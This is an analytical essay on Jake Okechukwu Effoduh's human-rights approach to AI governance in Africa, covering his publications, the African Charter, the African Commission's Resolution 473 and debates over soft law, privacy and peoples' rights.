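# Jake Okechukwu Effoduh's human-rights framework for governing artificial intelligence

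## Effoduh's work and the legal background

Jake Okechukwu Effoduh is a Nigerian human-rights lawyer who teaches law at Toronto Metropolitan University in Canada. Most of Effoduh's writing on artificial intelligence (AI) concerns Africa, and it consistently proposes that governments base AI policy on the human-rights duties they already have. States have promised people privacy, equal treatment, dignity and the presumption of innocence in their own constitutions and in treaties such as the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human-rights treaty. Effoduh therefore argues that a state should study how an AI system may affect those rights before adopting it, should not let a machine's prediction alone settle a sensitive question, and should insist that technology bought abroad suit the people who will live with it. Those people must also be able to contest the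 result. Effoduh's motto, given on Toronto Metropolitan University's profile *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*, is "A system that cannot be challenged is not innovation but impunity." This summary reconstructs the framework from briefs, articles and talks, some of them written with others, because no single text contains all of it.

### Practice, research and policy advice

Effoduh came to law through radio, presenting a weekly programme in Nigeria for BBC Media Action, the BBC's development charity, on subjects such as police brutality and job discrimination. Effoduh later told Osgoode Hall Law School about some of the interviewees: "I felt like I should have been leading them to court." Effoduh went on to earn law degrees from Abuja, Oxford and Osgoode, and spent several years as a partner in a Nigerian firm. According to Toronto Metropolitan University, Effoduh has advocated before the UN Human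 Rights Council, the Inter-American Commission, the regional courts of East and West Africa, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union body that promotes and interprets the Charter and hears complaints under it. The CV published by Osgoode also lists a place on an expert panel on technology and human rights at the African Commission's November 2020 session.

Effoduh's interest in AI dates from 2016, when he sat on a panel about regulating it at a World Economic Forum meeting in China. His later doctoral research at Osgoode is about how AI gains legitimacy in anglophone Africa, meaning how governments and users come to accept it as a proper way of doing things. It also covers whether AI will ease or worsen the difficulty human-rights activists there have in winning popular legitimacy.

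Effoduh (2024), in *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI*, describes fieldwork that lasted twenty months, with breaks, and included interviews with 255 people, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Cattle herders in Kenya used software that diagnosed disease from photographs. It regularly labelled their lean Boran and Sahiwal cows undernourished because its template for a healthy weight resembled larger Western breeds such as the Holstein. The herders suspected this but could not confirm it, and they had no way to tell the developers. Currency dealers in Abuja had an exchange-rate app that covered more than forty currencies but filed the Nigerian naira under "other". Most of the systems Effoduh came across were imports, and companies hosted some as far away as Estonia. The herders' and dealers' experiences show where the worry about imported systems comes from, but Effoduh does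 not measure how often such tools went wrong.

Effoduh started the Toronto post on 1 January 2024, after serving as chief counsel of the Africa–Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Innovation Consortium, a research network that built COVID-19 dashboards for African governments. Toronto Metropolitan University credits Effoduh with contributions to AI policy in Canada, the United States, Brazil, Kenya, South Africa, China and Nigeria, and with training judges as a UNESCO expert on AI and the rule of law. Osgoode says that Effoduh led the drafting of Nigeria's AI policy. Both accounts come from universities' profiles of their own people, and such profiles are poor evidence of how much of the advice governments took.

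Effoduh also belongs to Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL), a school of scholarship which holds that international law has helped to sustain colonial hierarchies. Its members study treaties, courts and trade rules from the standpoint of former European colonies. They share no fixed method, as Afronomicslaw's *Alternative Governance System* points out, but most want to remake international law rather than discard it. This affiliation puts Effoduh in the awkward position of relying on human-rights treaties while distrusting the legal order that produced them.

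### The main texts

- The policy brief of November 2021. Effoduh (2021), in *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria*, wrote alone, for the digital-rights organisation Paradigm Initiative, at a time when Nigeria was preparing its first national AI strategy. Its seven recommendations are the closest Effoduh comes to a working programme.
- The book chapter of 2024. Effoduh (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights in Africa*, again the sole author, surveys the subject for a LexisNexis volume on AI and African law. The chapter starts from a very broad definition, on which AI is any machine or program that can recreate at least one element of human intelligence.
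- The Carnegie article of April 2024. This is the fieldwork piece, which Effoduh wrote alone for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Its subject is explainability, the degree to which the people affected by an AI system can understand why it produced a result. One suggestion is to train local people, such as midwives, to do the explaining.
- The *Data & Policy* article of August 2024. Effoduh, Akpudo and Kong (2024), in *Toward a trustworthy and inclusive data governance policy*, stretch the Nigerian brief to the whole continent, often in the same words, so the two texts are better read as one argument than as two that agree. The article also features the Africa–Canada consortium as an example of good practice; all three authors were affiliated with it.
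- The *TWAIL Review* reflection of August 2025. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, compare the harvesting of African data with colonial extraction and want international law to recognise data sovereignty, a state's control over the data its people generate. (The journal's PDF reverses the names, to Mudeyi and Effoduh.)
- The article on legal infrastructure. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, argue that richer states have a legal duty to help poorer ones share in AI, and they find that duty in a binding treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The journal volume bears the date 2024, but one footnote cites a web page visited on 17 November 2025, so the text is more recent than it looks.
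- The *Science and Public Policy* article of 2026. Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, writes alone and more severely. African governments, on this account, copy foreign models of AI regulation and call the result sovereignty.

In a 2025 reflection, Effoduh and Mudeyi praised the African Union's Continental AI Strategy as "an act of defiance against digital coloniality". In 2026, Effoduh used the same strategy as one of his main examples of imitation, alongside national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria. The two views can be reconciled, since a strategy can aim to resist digital coloniality while copying its mechanisms from elsewhere, but the emphasis has plainly shifted.

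### Treaties, soft law and ethics principles

Effoduh's texts cite legal and non-legal documents side by side. Effoduh and colleagues list the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, the European Union's AI Act and the African Commission's 2021 resolution on AI and human rights (Resolution 473) together as "AI policy frameworks". Of those four, only the AI Act is legislation that imposes enforceable duties. An argument based on legal obligation has to distinguish between the two kinds of document.

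A treaty binds the states that formally consent to it by ratifying it. Breaking it is a legal wrong, even where no court can act on the breach. A treaty's effect inside a country depends on that country's constitution. In Nigeria, a treaty has no force in the courts until parliament enacts it. Parliament enacted the African Charter in 1983, and in *Abacha v Fawehinmi* (2000) the Supreme Court held that Nigerian judges must apply it, though the constitution ranks above it. Lawyers can therefore rely on the Charter in ordinary Nigerian courts.

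Soft law consists of resolutions, guidelines and declarations that carry authority but are not in themselves legally binding. One example is the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. They say that states must protect rights and companies should respect them, but they create no new legal duty for companies. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law* reports a recent example, Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights, which the UN Human Rights Council adopted without a vote on 6 October 2026. Judges use such texts to interpret vague treaty language, and states sometimes turn them into treaties. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights began in 1948 as a non-binding resolution, and in 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two treaties that put most of its content into binding form.

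Voluntary ethics principles for AI are statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, that are not legally binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the best-known set in 2019. The third of its five values is that AI should be transparent enough for people to know when they are dealing with it and to challenge the outcome, but a borrower rejected by an algorithm cannot sue under it. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has much wider backing, with 193 adopting states according to CSEA, a Nigerian research institute.

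These two examples cause some confusion. They set out ethical principles, but they are also soft law because governments adopted them through international organisations. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit each recommendation to their national authorities within a year and to report on what they did about it, but not to carry it out. A company's own code of AI ethics carries no such obligations, and the company can rewrite it at will.

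### Who the African Charter binds, and who applies it

The Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, adopted the Charter in 1981, and it came into force in 1986. All fifty-five members of the Union have ratified it except Morocco, one of the two countries in Effoduh's 2026 article. Article 1 requires the states that ratified to recognise the Charter's rights and to pass laws or take other measures to give effect to them. Companies are not parties, so the Charter affects a software firm in Lagos or California only through what a state does to regulate it.

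As Effoduh and colleagues acknowledge, the Charter has no provision directly about AI, so much depends on how the African Commission interprets it. The Commission has eleven members, who serve in a personal capacity, and is based in Banjul, in The Gambia. To promote the Charter, it conducts studies, visits countries and drafts principles on which governments can base their laws. Resolution 473 is part of this promotional work. The Commission can also interpret the Charter when a state or an African Union institution asks. Each state must report to it every two years on what it has done to carry out the treaty, though many reports arrive years late. The Commission then questions the government and publishes observations.

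The Commission also hears complaints from states and, far more often, from individuals and non-governmental organisations. The complainant need not be the victim, but must normally have tried the national courts first. In the case most relevant to technology companies, two organisations complained that Nigeria's military government had let a consortium of the state oil company and Shell poison the land of the Ogoni people in the Niger Delta. In 2001 the Commission found that Nigeria had violated several Charter rights, partly by failing to protect the Ogoni from the oil companies, and called for compensation and a clean-up. It addressed its decision to Nigeria and had no power to hear a complaint against Shell.

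The Commission also could not force Nigeria to comply. The Charter lets it make recommendations but does not make its findings on complaints binding. The Commission holds that a state which ratified the treaty must in good faith respect the findings of the body the treaty created, but governments do not always agree. When the Commission decided in 2010 in favour of Kenneth Good, an academic whom Botswana had deported after he criticised its government, Botswana replied that the decision did not bind it. The findings are best understood as authoritative interpretations of a binding treaty. They give national judges and campaigners strong support but have little effect on a government that has already decided not to comply.

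The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, in Arusha, Tanzania, is a separate body with its own treaty, a 1998 protocol that came into force in 2004. Its judgments are binding, but fewer states have accepted it, a little over thirty, and an individual can go to it directly only if the state concerned has made an extra declaration allowing this. About a dozen states have made the declaration, and Rwanda, Tanzania, Benin and Côte d'Ivoire later withdrew theirs. Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, where Effoduh did most of the fieldwork, all accepted the Court without making the declaration. Someone there with a grievance about an algorithm would have to complain to the Commission and hope that it referred the case to the Court. The Commission occasionally does this, as it did in 2012 with a complaint from the Ogiek, a forest people in Kenya. The Court ruled against Kenya in 2017 and ordered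 compensation and the return of land in 2022. In 2023 Kenyan authorities were again evicting Ogiek families from the Mau Forest.

West Africans can also take human-rights cases to the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which applies the Charter, issues binding judgments and does not require complainants to try national courts first. Effoduh wrote a master's thesis on the court and then several studies of it with the legal scholar Obiora Okafor and others. One of these, published in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* in 2022, examines how the court's rulings have affected the behaviour of Nigeria's executive, an impact its title calls "modest".

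## Why human-rights law rather than voluntary ethics principles

If human-rights rulings have so modest an effect, ethics principles may look like the better tool, since governments and companies agree to them far more readily. Effoduh's reasons for preferring rights are spread over several texts. Reconstructed, the argument runs:

1. AI already affects rights that states have accepted. Effoduh states this in the 2021 brief on Nigeria, and more bluntly in Toronto Metropolitan University Magazine's *How TMU’s Jake Effoduh prepares law students for AI’s real impacts*: "AI is reshaping our rights".
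2. Ethics principles name nobody who must carry them out, and they give nobody a remedy. This premise is supplied. Effoduh comes near it in a podcast interview, Frazier, Effoduh and Patja's *Jake Effoduh on AI and the Global South* (2024). There Effoduh separates soft international agreements from hard law and sees "a lot of value" in companies' own principles, but thinks that accountability for harm also takes rules from above.
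3. The AI ethics debate mostly reflects the concerns of rich countries. Mudeyi and Effoduh state this outright in their 2025 reflection, where they blame the "moral anxieties of the Global North".
4. Law gives people a way to challenge a system. On the Toronto Metropolitan University profile, Effoduh says that justice begins with "the right to contest the machine". That is a motto and a demand. The claim that law already meets the demand is supplied.

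Governance should therefore start from legal obligations. Effoduh and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that data governance "should be premised on human rights principles", but principles are not in themselves legal obligations.

The reconstruction separates law from ethics more sharply than Effoduh does. The Africa–Canada consortium, which the 2024 article presents as a model, follows six ethical principles from the World Health Organization as well as privacy statutes. It even describes obeying those statutes as a "principles-based ethics approach".

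### Does AI already affect accepted rights?

Effoduh's Nigerian examples include two robots that identify and screen air passengers. The 2021 brief also warns against software that flags people as likely terrorists because of their travel history or religion, since they have a constitutional right to be presumed innocent. Effoduh and colleagues also cite Uganda, which has facial recognition technology bought from abroad that foreigners may also control, and South Africa, where a private database tracks cars. They fear that combining this database with face-recognising cameras could recreate the passbooks that restricted Black people's movements under apartheid. *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa* (Mutuma, 2025) lists health care, finance, law and transport among the fields where AI is already used in Africa.

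Much of this evidence is about risk. The South African system "may be" fuelling a digital apartheid, and the brief's warning about predictive policing relies on research into American police departments. Still, the premise requires only that AI affects these rights, and a camera that identifies passengers plainly affects privacy.

The camera may still be lawful. Kate Jones, writing for the British think tank Chatham House in 2023, calls it a myth that human rights are absolute. Jones says the law permits facial recognition if there are good reasons of safety or security and the system has proper limits. Nigeria's constitution similarly allows parliament to restrict privacy for public safety if the restriction is reasonably justifiable in a democracy. Effoduh and colleagues suggest a stricter approach, in which governments treat powerful AI in policing, education and employment as "unacceptable"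 until there is enough local data to run it properly. That may be wise policy, but existing human-rights law does not require it.

### Duties, remedies and the documents Effoduh cites

The best support for the premise about duties comes from the legal scholar Kinfe Yilma's *From Principles to Process* (2025), which borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A right is a ground for somebody's duty, so whoever asserts a right can usually identify a person or body that owes them something. A principle leaves open who must act and what they must do. For example, "AI should be fair" could be addressed to a programmer, a bank or a ministry, and each could reasonably assume that one of the others is responsible.

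Jones adds that courts do not provide remedies for breaches of ethics, and that the number of competing codes makes it hard to hold anyone to one of them. The research group AlgorithmWatch had counted 173 sets of AI guidelines by January 2024. Nkwo and Adamu, in *AI “Ethics Shopping” and “Governance Shrinking” in Africa*, argue that African governments and Western-led corporate bodies may be shopping among such codes and so shrinking actual governance.

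But human-rights law has a similar gap for companies. Like the African Charter, international human-rights law as a whole applies to companies only through national legislation, as Yilma points out. The legal scholar Lottie Lane finds companies' human-rights duties unclear. Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, writes that hopes of holding technology companies accountable for violations "remain largely unmet". National constitutions do not always fill the gap. Section 42 of Nigeria's constitution forbids discrimination by laws and by government action, so its wording does not cover a private lender whose algorithm marks down applicants from one ethnic group.

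The premise is right about ethics principles, but law has an advantage over them mainly against states. Even then, the advantage depends a good deal on which document a person relies on. For someone in Nigeria, the documents Effoduh cites differ as follows.

| Document | Legal force | Use to a person in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian constitution: dignity, presumption of innocence, privacy, expression, non-discrimination | Binding, and above all other Nigerian law | Can sue in a High Court |
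| African Charter | Binding treaty, enacted by parliament | Can rely on it in Nigerian courts and the ECOWAS court, or complain to the African Commission |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Binding treaty, not enacted by parliament | Judges may consult it; Nigeria has not accepted individual complaints to the UN committee |
| International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Binding treaty, not enacted; states may fulfil much of it gradually | The same, with vaguer duties |
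| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | Not a treaty | Can cite it in support of a claim |
| Resolution 473 | Soft law | Can cite it when arguing about what the Charter means |
| UN Guiding Principles | Soft law | Can press a company to live up to them, but cannot sue under them |

The 2021 brief recommends that Nigeria comply with the "International Bill of Rights", the customary name for two binding covenants and the non-binding Universal Declaration. A greater difficulty is that the binding documents in the table are general and older than modern AI, while the brief takes its AI-specific guidance from soft law. One source is a 2021 report in which the UN human rights office called for a moratorium on high-risk systems. Another is the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' Resolution 473 (2021), whose official title, *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study*, mentions only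 a study.

The framework therefore contains both law and voluntary principles. Resolution 473 still differs from a company's code of ethics, because a lawyer can use it to argue that an existing right applies to a new AI system. But the lawyer has to win that argument, because the resolution does not settle whether the right applies.

### Whose concerns does AI ethics reflect?

Mudeyi and Effoduh complain that AI ethics concentrates on privacy and transparency and neglects the colonial stereotypes that algorithms repeat, Africans' loss of control over their data, and the conditions of workers such as the low-paid Kenyans who review distressing material for technology companies. Yilma's evidence supports the complaint about where ethics guidelines come from. Nearly all the guidelines in AlgorithmWatch's inventory come from the Global North, and the surveys that Yilma reviews found none from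 Africa or Latin America. The imbalance has since narrowed, as about a dozen African countries have published AI strategies, which often include ethics principles.

The complaint about content is hard to reconcile with Effoduh's other work. The 2021 brief lists privacy first among the constitutional rights that an AI policy should emphasise, and the Kenyan cattle herders lacked transparency. Presumably Mudeyi and Effoduh mean that privacy matters to Africans too, but that the debate has its priorities wrong.

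A bigger difficulty is that the reflection makes the same charge against the OECD's voluntary principles and the European Union's AI Act, which is law. The charge can also be made against rights language. Kujenga Amani's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics for Peacebuilding Through African Epistemologies* (2024) counts "individual rights" among the Western foundations of existing AI ethics. When the UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, it had only four African members, and one of them, South Africa, abstained. If foreign origins discredit ethics principles, they also discredit much of human-rights law. The premise gives a reason to prefer law only when Africans had a real role in writing that law, which is why the African Charter matters so much to the argument.

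### Can people contest the machine?

International law contains a general right to a remedy. *Ethical Problems in AI and Digital Legislation in Nigeria (Part 4)*, a 2025 article in the Nigerian newspaper ThisDay, traces it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The article explains that AI undermines this right because people cannot easily challenge a decision whose basis they do not understand, and companies may protect the algorithm as a trade secret. The Global Campus of Human Rights describes the result as an "inequality of arms" between the person and the machine.

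Effoduh's response is explainability. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Effoduh says that its most important purpose is to let people question a decision and seek redress. But Effoduh adds that no international treaty obliges the industry to provide much explanation, and that people *should* have a right to refuse facial recognition before a flight. These are proposals for new law and do not show that existing law is sufficient.

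Ordinary Nigerian law is more helpful here than the treaties. A footnote in the 2021 brief mentions guidelines for public institutions under which nobody should face automated decision-making unless a statute allows it or they consent. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 goes further. With some exceptions, section 37 protects people from significant decisions based solely on automated processing of their data and requires safeguards, including a right to contest the decision. This is very close to Effoduh's right to contest the machine, and it can apply to private companies. It also closely follows Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which is awkward for Effoduh because he objects to copying European rules.

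### International law as part of the problem

Effoduh himself makes perhaps the most damaging case against relying on international law. In the 2025 reflection, Mudeyi and Effoduh apply the TWAIL critique to AI and conclude that international law helps to keep poor countries poor. They say the UN Guiding Principles "remain largely unenforced" for AI, so technology companies operate in the Global South with minimal oversight. Enforcement of the civil and political covenant, which protects privacy, is also weak, especially where companies have captured their regulators.

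They argue that other parts of international law work rather well, but for the wrong people. Bilateral investment treaties protect foreign companies against the governments of the countries where they invest, and World Trade Organization rules protect their intellectual property. An investor who thinks a government has broken an investment treaty can usually seek damages through arbitration, and courts in most countries will enforce the award. A Kenyan or Nigerian harmed by a foreign algorithm has no comparable remedy under the Guiding Principles.

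Mudeyi and Effoduh overstate how much investment treaties restrict lawmaking. They write that the treaties prevent countries from passing laws that hurt foreign profits, and give data protection as an example. Yet Effoduh and colleagues report that 33 of 54 African states already had data protection laws, according to UN figures from 2022, and Mudeyi and Effoduh themselves praise Nigeria's rules. The threat of arbitration may have weakened such laws or discouraged stricter ones, but they give no example of this.

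Weak enforcement of human-rights law is a poor reason to choose ethics principles, which have no enforcement at all. But it does remove any reason to be confident that a legal right will protect people once a government has recognised it. Mudeyi and Effoduh seem to accept this. They end by asking for regulation that is both "human rights-centered and sovereignty-driven".

Those two aims can conflict. A state with more control over its people's data can bargain harder with foreign companies, but it can also spy on its people more easily. According to the reflection itself, AI surveillance in Africa and Asia serves domestic elites as well as foreign powers. Jones would be wary for a related reason. According to the Chatham House paper, it would be "a rash move" to add group rights over data to the individual right to privacy, or to replace that right with them, after so many years of case law.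 Jones also thinks human rights have more international legitimacy than any other system of values, because every state has joined at least some of the treaties. A TWAIL scholar would reply that a state can join a treaty without having had a fair say in writing it. Both points seem correct, and the number of ratifications doesn't settle the disagreement.

### Foreign models and African traditions

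In the 2026 article, Effoduh extends the same suspicion to African governments, arguing that the foreign regulatory models they borrow are barely adapted to local knowledge or legal traditions. Effoduh calls this regulatory mimicry and thinks it keeps African governments dependent on outsiders. Effoduh's alternative is "epistemic sovereignty", roughly a society's power to decide for itself what counts as knowledge and which values its rules should serve. Effoduh would base it on public participation and on African philosophies such as Ubuntu, a southern African tradition in which people become fully human through their relations with others.

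The 2024 article partly meets that standard. Effoduh and colleagues warn against what the scholar Vincent Obia calls "regulatory annexation", importing foreign rules without properly adjusting them. They then describe the European Union's risk tiers and tell African policymakers to "follow suit". But they also propose changing the tiers to suit African conditions, and borrowing a rule for stated reasons is different from copying it. Nigeria's right to contest automated decisions could meet the same standard if it proved useful to Nigerians.

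Africans wrote the African Charter, so regional law partly answers the objection that human-rights law is a European import. But African authorship does not make governments obey the African Commission. It also does not guarantee that the Commission's AI standards will be distinctively African, since Resolution 473 includes fairness, transparency and accountability, which are also in the OECD's principles.

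African legal traditions could supply more distinctive content. In *S v Makwanyane* (1995), the case that ended the death penalty in South Africa, several judges of the Constitutional Court drew on ubuntu to explain what dignity required. Ubuntu gained a duty-holder and a remedy because the judges used it to interpret an enforceable constitution. Outside such a legal setting, ubuntu, like fairness in a corporate code, does not specify who must do what, and a government can claim to honour it without changing its conduct.

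People may also disagree about who speaks for a community's values. Effoduh told Frazier and colleagues that software claiming to detect sexual orientation might pass for a fun project in California but would be dangerous in Uganda, where the law punishes gay people severely. Ugandan politicians defend that law as a protection of African values. Admirers of Ubuntu would say that persecution violates it, but a gay Ugandan would probably rather have an individual right than a debate about relational personhood. Such a right doesn't guarantee protection either, as Uganda's Constitutional Court upheld most of the Anti-Homosexuality Act in 2024.

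### Harms that law does not yet name

None of the scholars who favour rights wants to abolish AI ethics. In a Chatham House paper, Jones argues that human rights are a neglected baseline: many sets of AI principles never mention them, and of those that do, only about 15 per cent use them as a framework. But Jones also says that ethics usefully precedes and supplements regulation, and that neither can replace the other. Yilma wants those who write ethics principles to align them with national and international law.

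One reason to keep ethics principles is that they can be in place years before binding law. The European Union published ethics guidelines for AI in 2019 and proposed its AI Act in 2021, but the act only entered into force in 2024. Yilma observes that principles still fill the gap in places without AI legislation, including most of Africa. In *Strategy as Governance*, Yilma and Wodajo (2025) describe African policymakers as working mainly through policy documents that emphasise AI's economic opportunities. A firm there that waited for binding rules before limiting its conduct could lawfully do a great deal of damage.

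Some harms caused by AI may not violate human rights. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Effoduh recalls advising a Nigerian cement company whose casual labourers had injured their backs carrying heavy bags. Effoduh suggested breaks, braces and a daily limit on the number of bags. The company instead bought an AI-enabled packing machine from Germany and told 250 men not to come back. When Effoduh objected, the chief executive asked what exactly Effoduh wanted the company to do. The economic and social covenant recognises a right to safe working conditions, so the men had a plausible human-rights complaint about their backs. Replacing them with a machine removed the basis for that complaint, and human-rights law does not generally forbid employers to do this.

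## What the African Charter and Resolution 473 contribute

The African Charter would probably not have saved the 250 men's jobs either. Article 15 gives everyone the right to work "under equitable and satisfactory conditions", which is mainly about how employers treat the workers they keep. Most of the Charter's individual rights resemble those in the UN covenants, though it offers less on privacy. It goes much further than the covenants in the rights it gives to whole peoples and the duties it places on individuals.

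### The Charter's articles applied to AI

The Charter dates from 1981, so applying it to AI requires working out which article covers which use. The fullest attempt is the African Commission's *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), released as a draft for comment in April 2025. The examples in the table come from this study.

| Articles | What they guarantee | Where AI comes in |
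|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Charter rights without discrimination; equality before the law | Hiring or credit-scoring software that marks women down |
| 5 | Dignity; a ban on exploitation and degradation | Invasive surveillance; profiting from people's data without their consent |
| 7 | Fair trial, including the presumption of innocence, a defence and an appeal | Court software whose reasoning nobody can examine |
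| 9 | Receiving information and expressing opinions | Moderation software that deletes lawful posts |
| 15 | Work on fair conditions, with equal pay | Software that monitors employees' behaviour |
| 16 | The best attainable physical and mental health | Medical tools that nobody has tested against local diseases |
| 17 | Education and cultural life | Automated marking with cultural biases |
| 19 and 20 | Equality between peoples, freedom from domination, self-determination | Dependence on foreign systems that influence national policy |
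| 21 and 22 | Peoples' control of their wealth and resources; development | Mining for AI hardware that leaves nearby communities poor |
| 27 to 29 | Individuals' duties to family, society, the state and one another | Developers' responsibility for what their systems do to a community |

Article 7 of the African Charter has the clearest consequences for AI. A defendant cannot cross-examine a program, and an appeal court cannot correct reasoning that nobody can reconstruct. A right of appeal therefore implies that judges must be able to give reasons for their decisions, whatever software they used. This makes explainability, one of Effoduh's concerns, a legal requirement, at least in court. Article 7 is less helpful outside court, for example to someone whose bank has refused them a loan.

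Many governments promise in their AI strategies to "mitigate" bias, but the study points out that the human-rights treaties they have ratified oblige them to eliminate discrimination, and that a promise to mitigate it accepts that some will remain. The study also doubts that any statistical measure of fairness can satisfy a right that depends so much on context. It is right about the law. But human loan officers discriminate too, and a state that banned every imperfect program might leave people with something worse. A sensible reading is that a state may use a system that reduces discrimination, but may not treat the reduction as compliance and still owes a remedy to those it wrongs.

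Article 5 is harder to apply than the Commission's language about it suggests. "When dignity is lost, everything is lost," the Commission wrote in a 2015 decision against Côte d'Ivoire. The drafters call the African Charter the only regional instrument with a free-standing right to dignity, but Article 1 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also contains one. The ban on exploitation looks more useful against technology companies. However, the examples Article 5 gives are slavery, torture and degrading treatment, and a company that trains a model on somebody's photographs could reasonably argue that its conduct is far less serious.

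The Charter's rights to work, health and education have an advantage over their equivalents in the UN's economic and social covenant, because the Charter does not expressly let states fulfil them gradually. The Commission has softened this in practice. In a 2003 case about psychiatric patients in The Gambia, it acknowledged the poverty of many African countries and read Article 16 as requiring concrete steps within available resources. The drafters nevertheless write of states' "obligation to ensure equitable access to AI technologies", which seems too strong for a government that cannot yet supply its clinics with electricity.

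It is unclear whether the duties in Articles 27 to 29 bind companies, which are not parties to the Charter. The study's governance chapter asserts that the duties can bind technology developers, including companies, but an earlier part of the study treats this as an open question. The earlier view is more convincing, because the Charter places the duties on "every individual", and some of them, such as supporting one's parents, make no sense for a corporation. A government could also cite the duties to defend the surveillance that Effoduh fears, since Article 27 requires people to exercise their rights with due regard to "collective security, morality and common interest".

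### What peoples' rights add

Suppose a company pays cattle herders in a district a small sum for photographs of their animals, deletes the names and trains a disease-detection model on the pictures. Every herder who took part agreed, and no personal data remain, so a law based on individual consent would barely apply. Yet the company now knows a great deal about the district's herds. An insurer could use that knowledge to raise premiums for everyone there, including herders who refused to take part, and the company could sell the software to the herders whose animals it was trained on. No single herder has lost much, but the community has given away something valuable without making a collective decision to do so.

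Under the Charter, the community could complain collectively. Article 19 forbids the domination of one people by another. Article 21 gives peoples the right to freely dispose of their wealth and natural resources, entitles them to compensation if these are plundered, and requires states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation, particularly by international monopolies. Article 22 gives peoples a right to economic, social and cultural development.

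The Commission has already enforced such rights over land. Kenya had evicted the Endorois, a herding people, from the shores of Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. In 2010 the Commission found violations of Articles 21 and 22, among others, because the government had not properly consulted the Endorois or given them a fair share of the benefits.

Data are a harder case, because copying a photograph does not deprive anyone of the original, whereas the Endorois lost the use of their land. The African Commission's study calls data a valuable form of property and compares their extraction to colonial extraction, but it does not explain who owns a dataset drawn from thousands of people or how to price it. Article 22 looks like the better basis for the herders' claim. The Endorois won their right-to-development claim partly because of how the government had treated them, and the herders could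 likewise demand consultation and a share of the proceeds without first proving that they owned the data.

It is also unclear who would speak for the herders. The Charter does not define a people, and Article 21 names both peoples and states as exercising the right to resources. A government could sell the herders' data abroad and claim to be exercising that right for them. The Endorois and Ogoni decisions count against that claim, because in both the Commission upheld a community's rights against its own state. For the same reason, peoples' rights differ from the data sovereignty that Mudeyi and Effoduh want for states. Neither decision shows what should happen when the elders refuse a project that some of the herders want to join.

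### The missing right to privacy

The African Charter has no article on privacy, the obvious right to invoke against facial recognition, although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both have one. In the preamble to Resolution 473, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights still lists privacy among "various rights under the African Charter", which is accurate only if the Charter protects privacy by implication.

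Articles 60 and 61 help the Commission to reach that result. Article 60 requires it to draw inspiration from international human-rights law, including African instruments, the Universal Declaration and other UN texts. Article 61 adds sources such as treaties that African states have recognised, African practices consistent with international norms, general principles of law and earlier decisions. Privacy appears in many of these sources. But the two articles guide interpretation of the Charter and do not add rights to it, so the Commission must still attach privacy to an existing right.

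The African Commission has mainly based the right to privacy on freedom of expression, which Article 9 of the Charter protects. The Commission's 2019 Declaration of Principles on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa includes a right to privacy that covers confidential communications and personal information. The Declaration rejects indiscriminate collection of people's communications, calls for data protection laws, and asks states to ensure that internet companies' use of AI is compatible with human rights. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) and four members of the Digital Rights Alliance Africa, a network of civil-society groups, point out in ICNL's *Comments and Input* that the Commission has repeatedly treated privacy as implied by other Charter rights. They also cite its resolutions on internet freedom and on the surveillance of journalists and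 human-rights defenders.

Freedom of expression is a persuasive basis for a right to privacy in cases of surveillance, because people who think the police are reading their messages will write less freely. It is a much weaker basis when a hospital sells its patients' scans to a software company, since the sale may not affect their freedom to speak. Dignity or health would be a better basis there. The Commission has combined articles before, in the Ogoni case, where it found a right to housing that the Charter never mentions by combining the rights to property and health with the protection of the family. Finding an implied right to privacy would be no bolder, though a government could object that it never agreed to one.

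The African Charter's lack of an express right to privacy matters most to people who have weak constitutions at home and must complain to the Commission. It is less of a problem in the courts of a country such as Nigeria, whose constitution expressly protects privacy. Some states have also accepted the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data protection, which came into force in 2023, but the Commission's study omits it from its survey of relevant African treaties. The study also has a section on freedom of religion but none on privacy. ICNL and its partners rightly criticise this lack of attention to privacy, and want governments to stop using facial recognition until comprehensive safeguards exist.

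### The seven paragraphs of Resolution 473

The resolution has a long preamble, in which the Commission worries about deepfakes, hate speech and moderation software that may delete evidence of human-rights abuses. Seven operative paragraphs follow:

1. States should ensure that AI is compatible with the rights and duties in the Charter and in other regional and international human-rights instruments. The paragraph also lists eleven "underlying principles", from dignity and privacy to fairness, transparency and economic development.
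2. States should ensure that imported systems fit African needs, and should seriously consider African values when they write AI policy. The stated aim is to address "global epistemic injustice", roughly the habit of discounting what Africans know.
3. States should ensure that the use of AI is transparent and that the people affected by its decisions can easily understand them.
4. States should work towards a "comprehensive legal and ethical governance framework" that ensures compliance with the Charter.
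5. The African Union and regional bodies should urgently take up the subject and develop a regional regulatory framework.
6. AI with far-reaching consequences for people must remain under meaningful human control, and this emerging norm should become a codified human-rights principle.
7. The Commission will carry out a study, with an African group of experts, in order to develop guidelines and norms.

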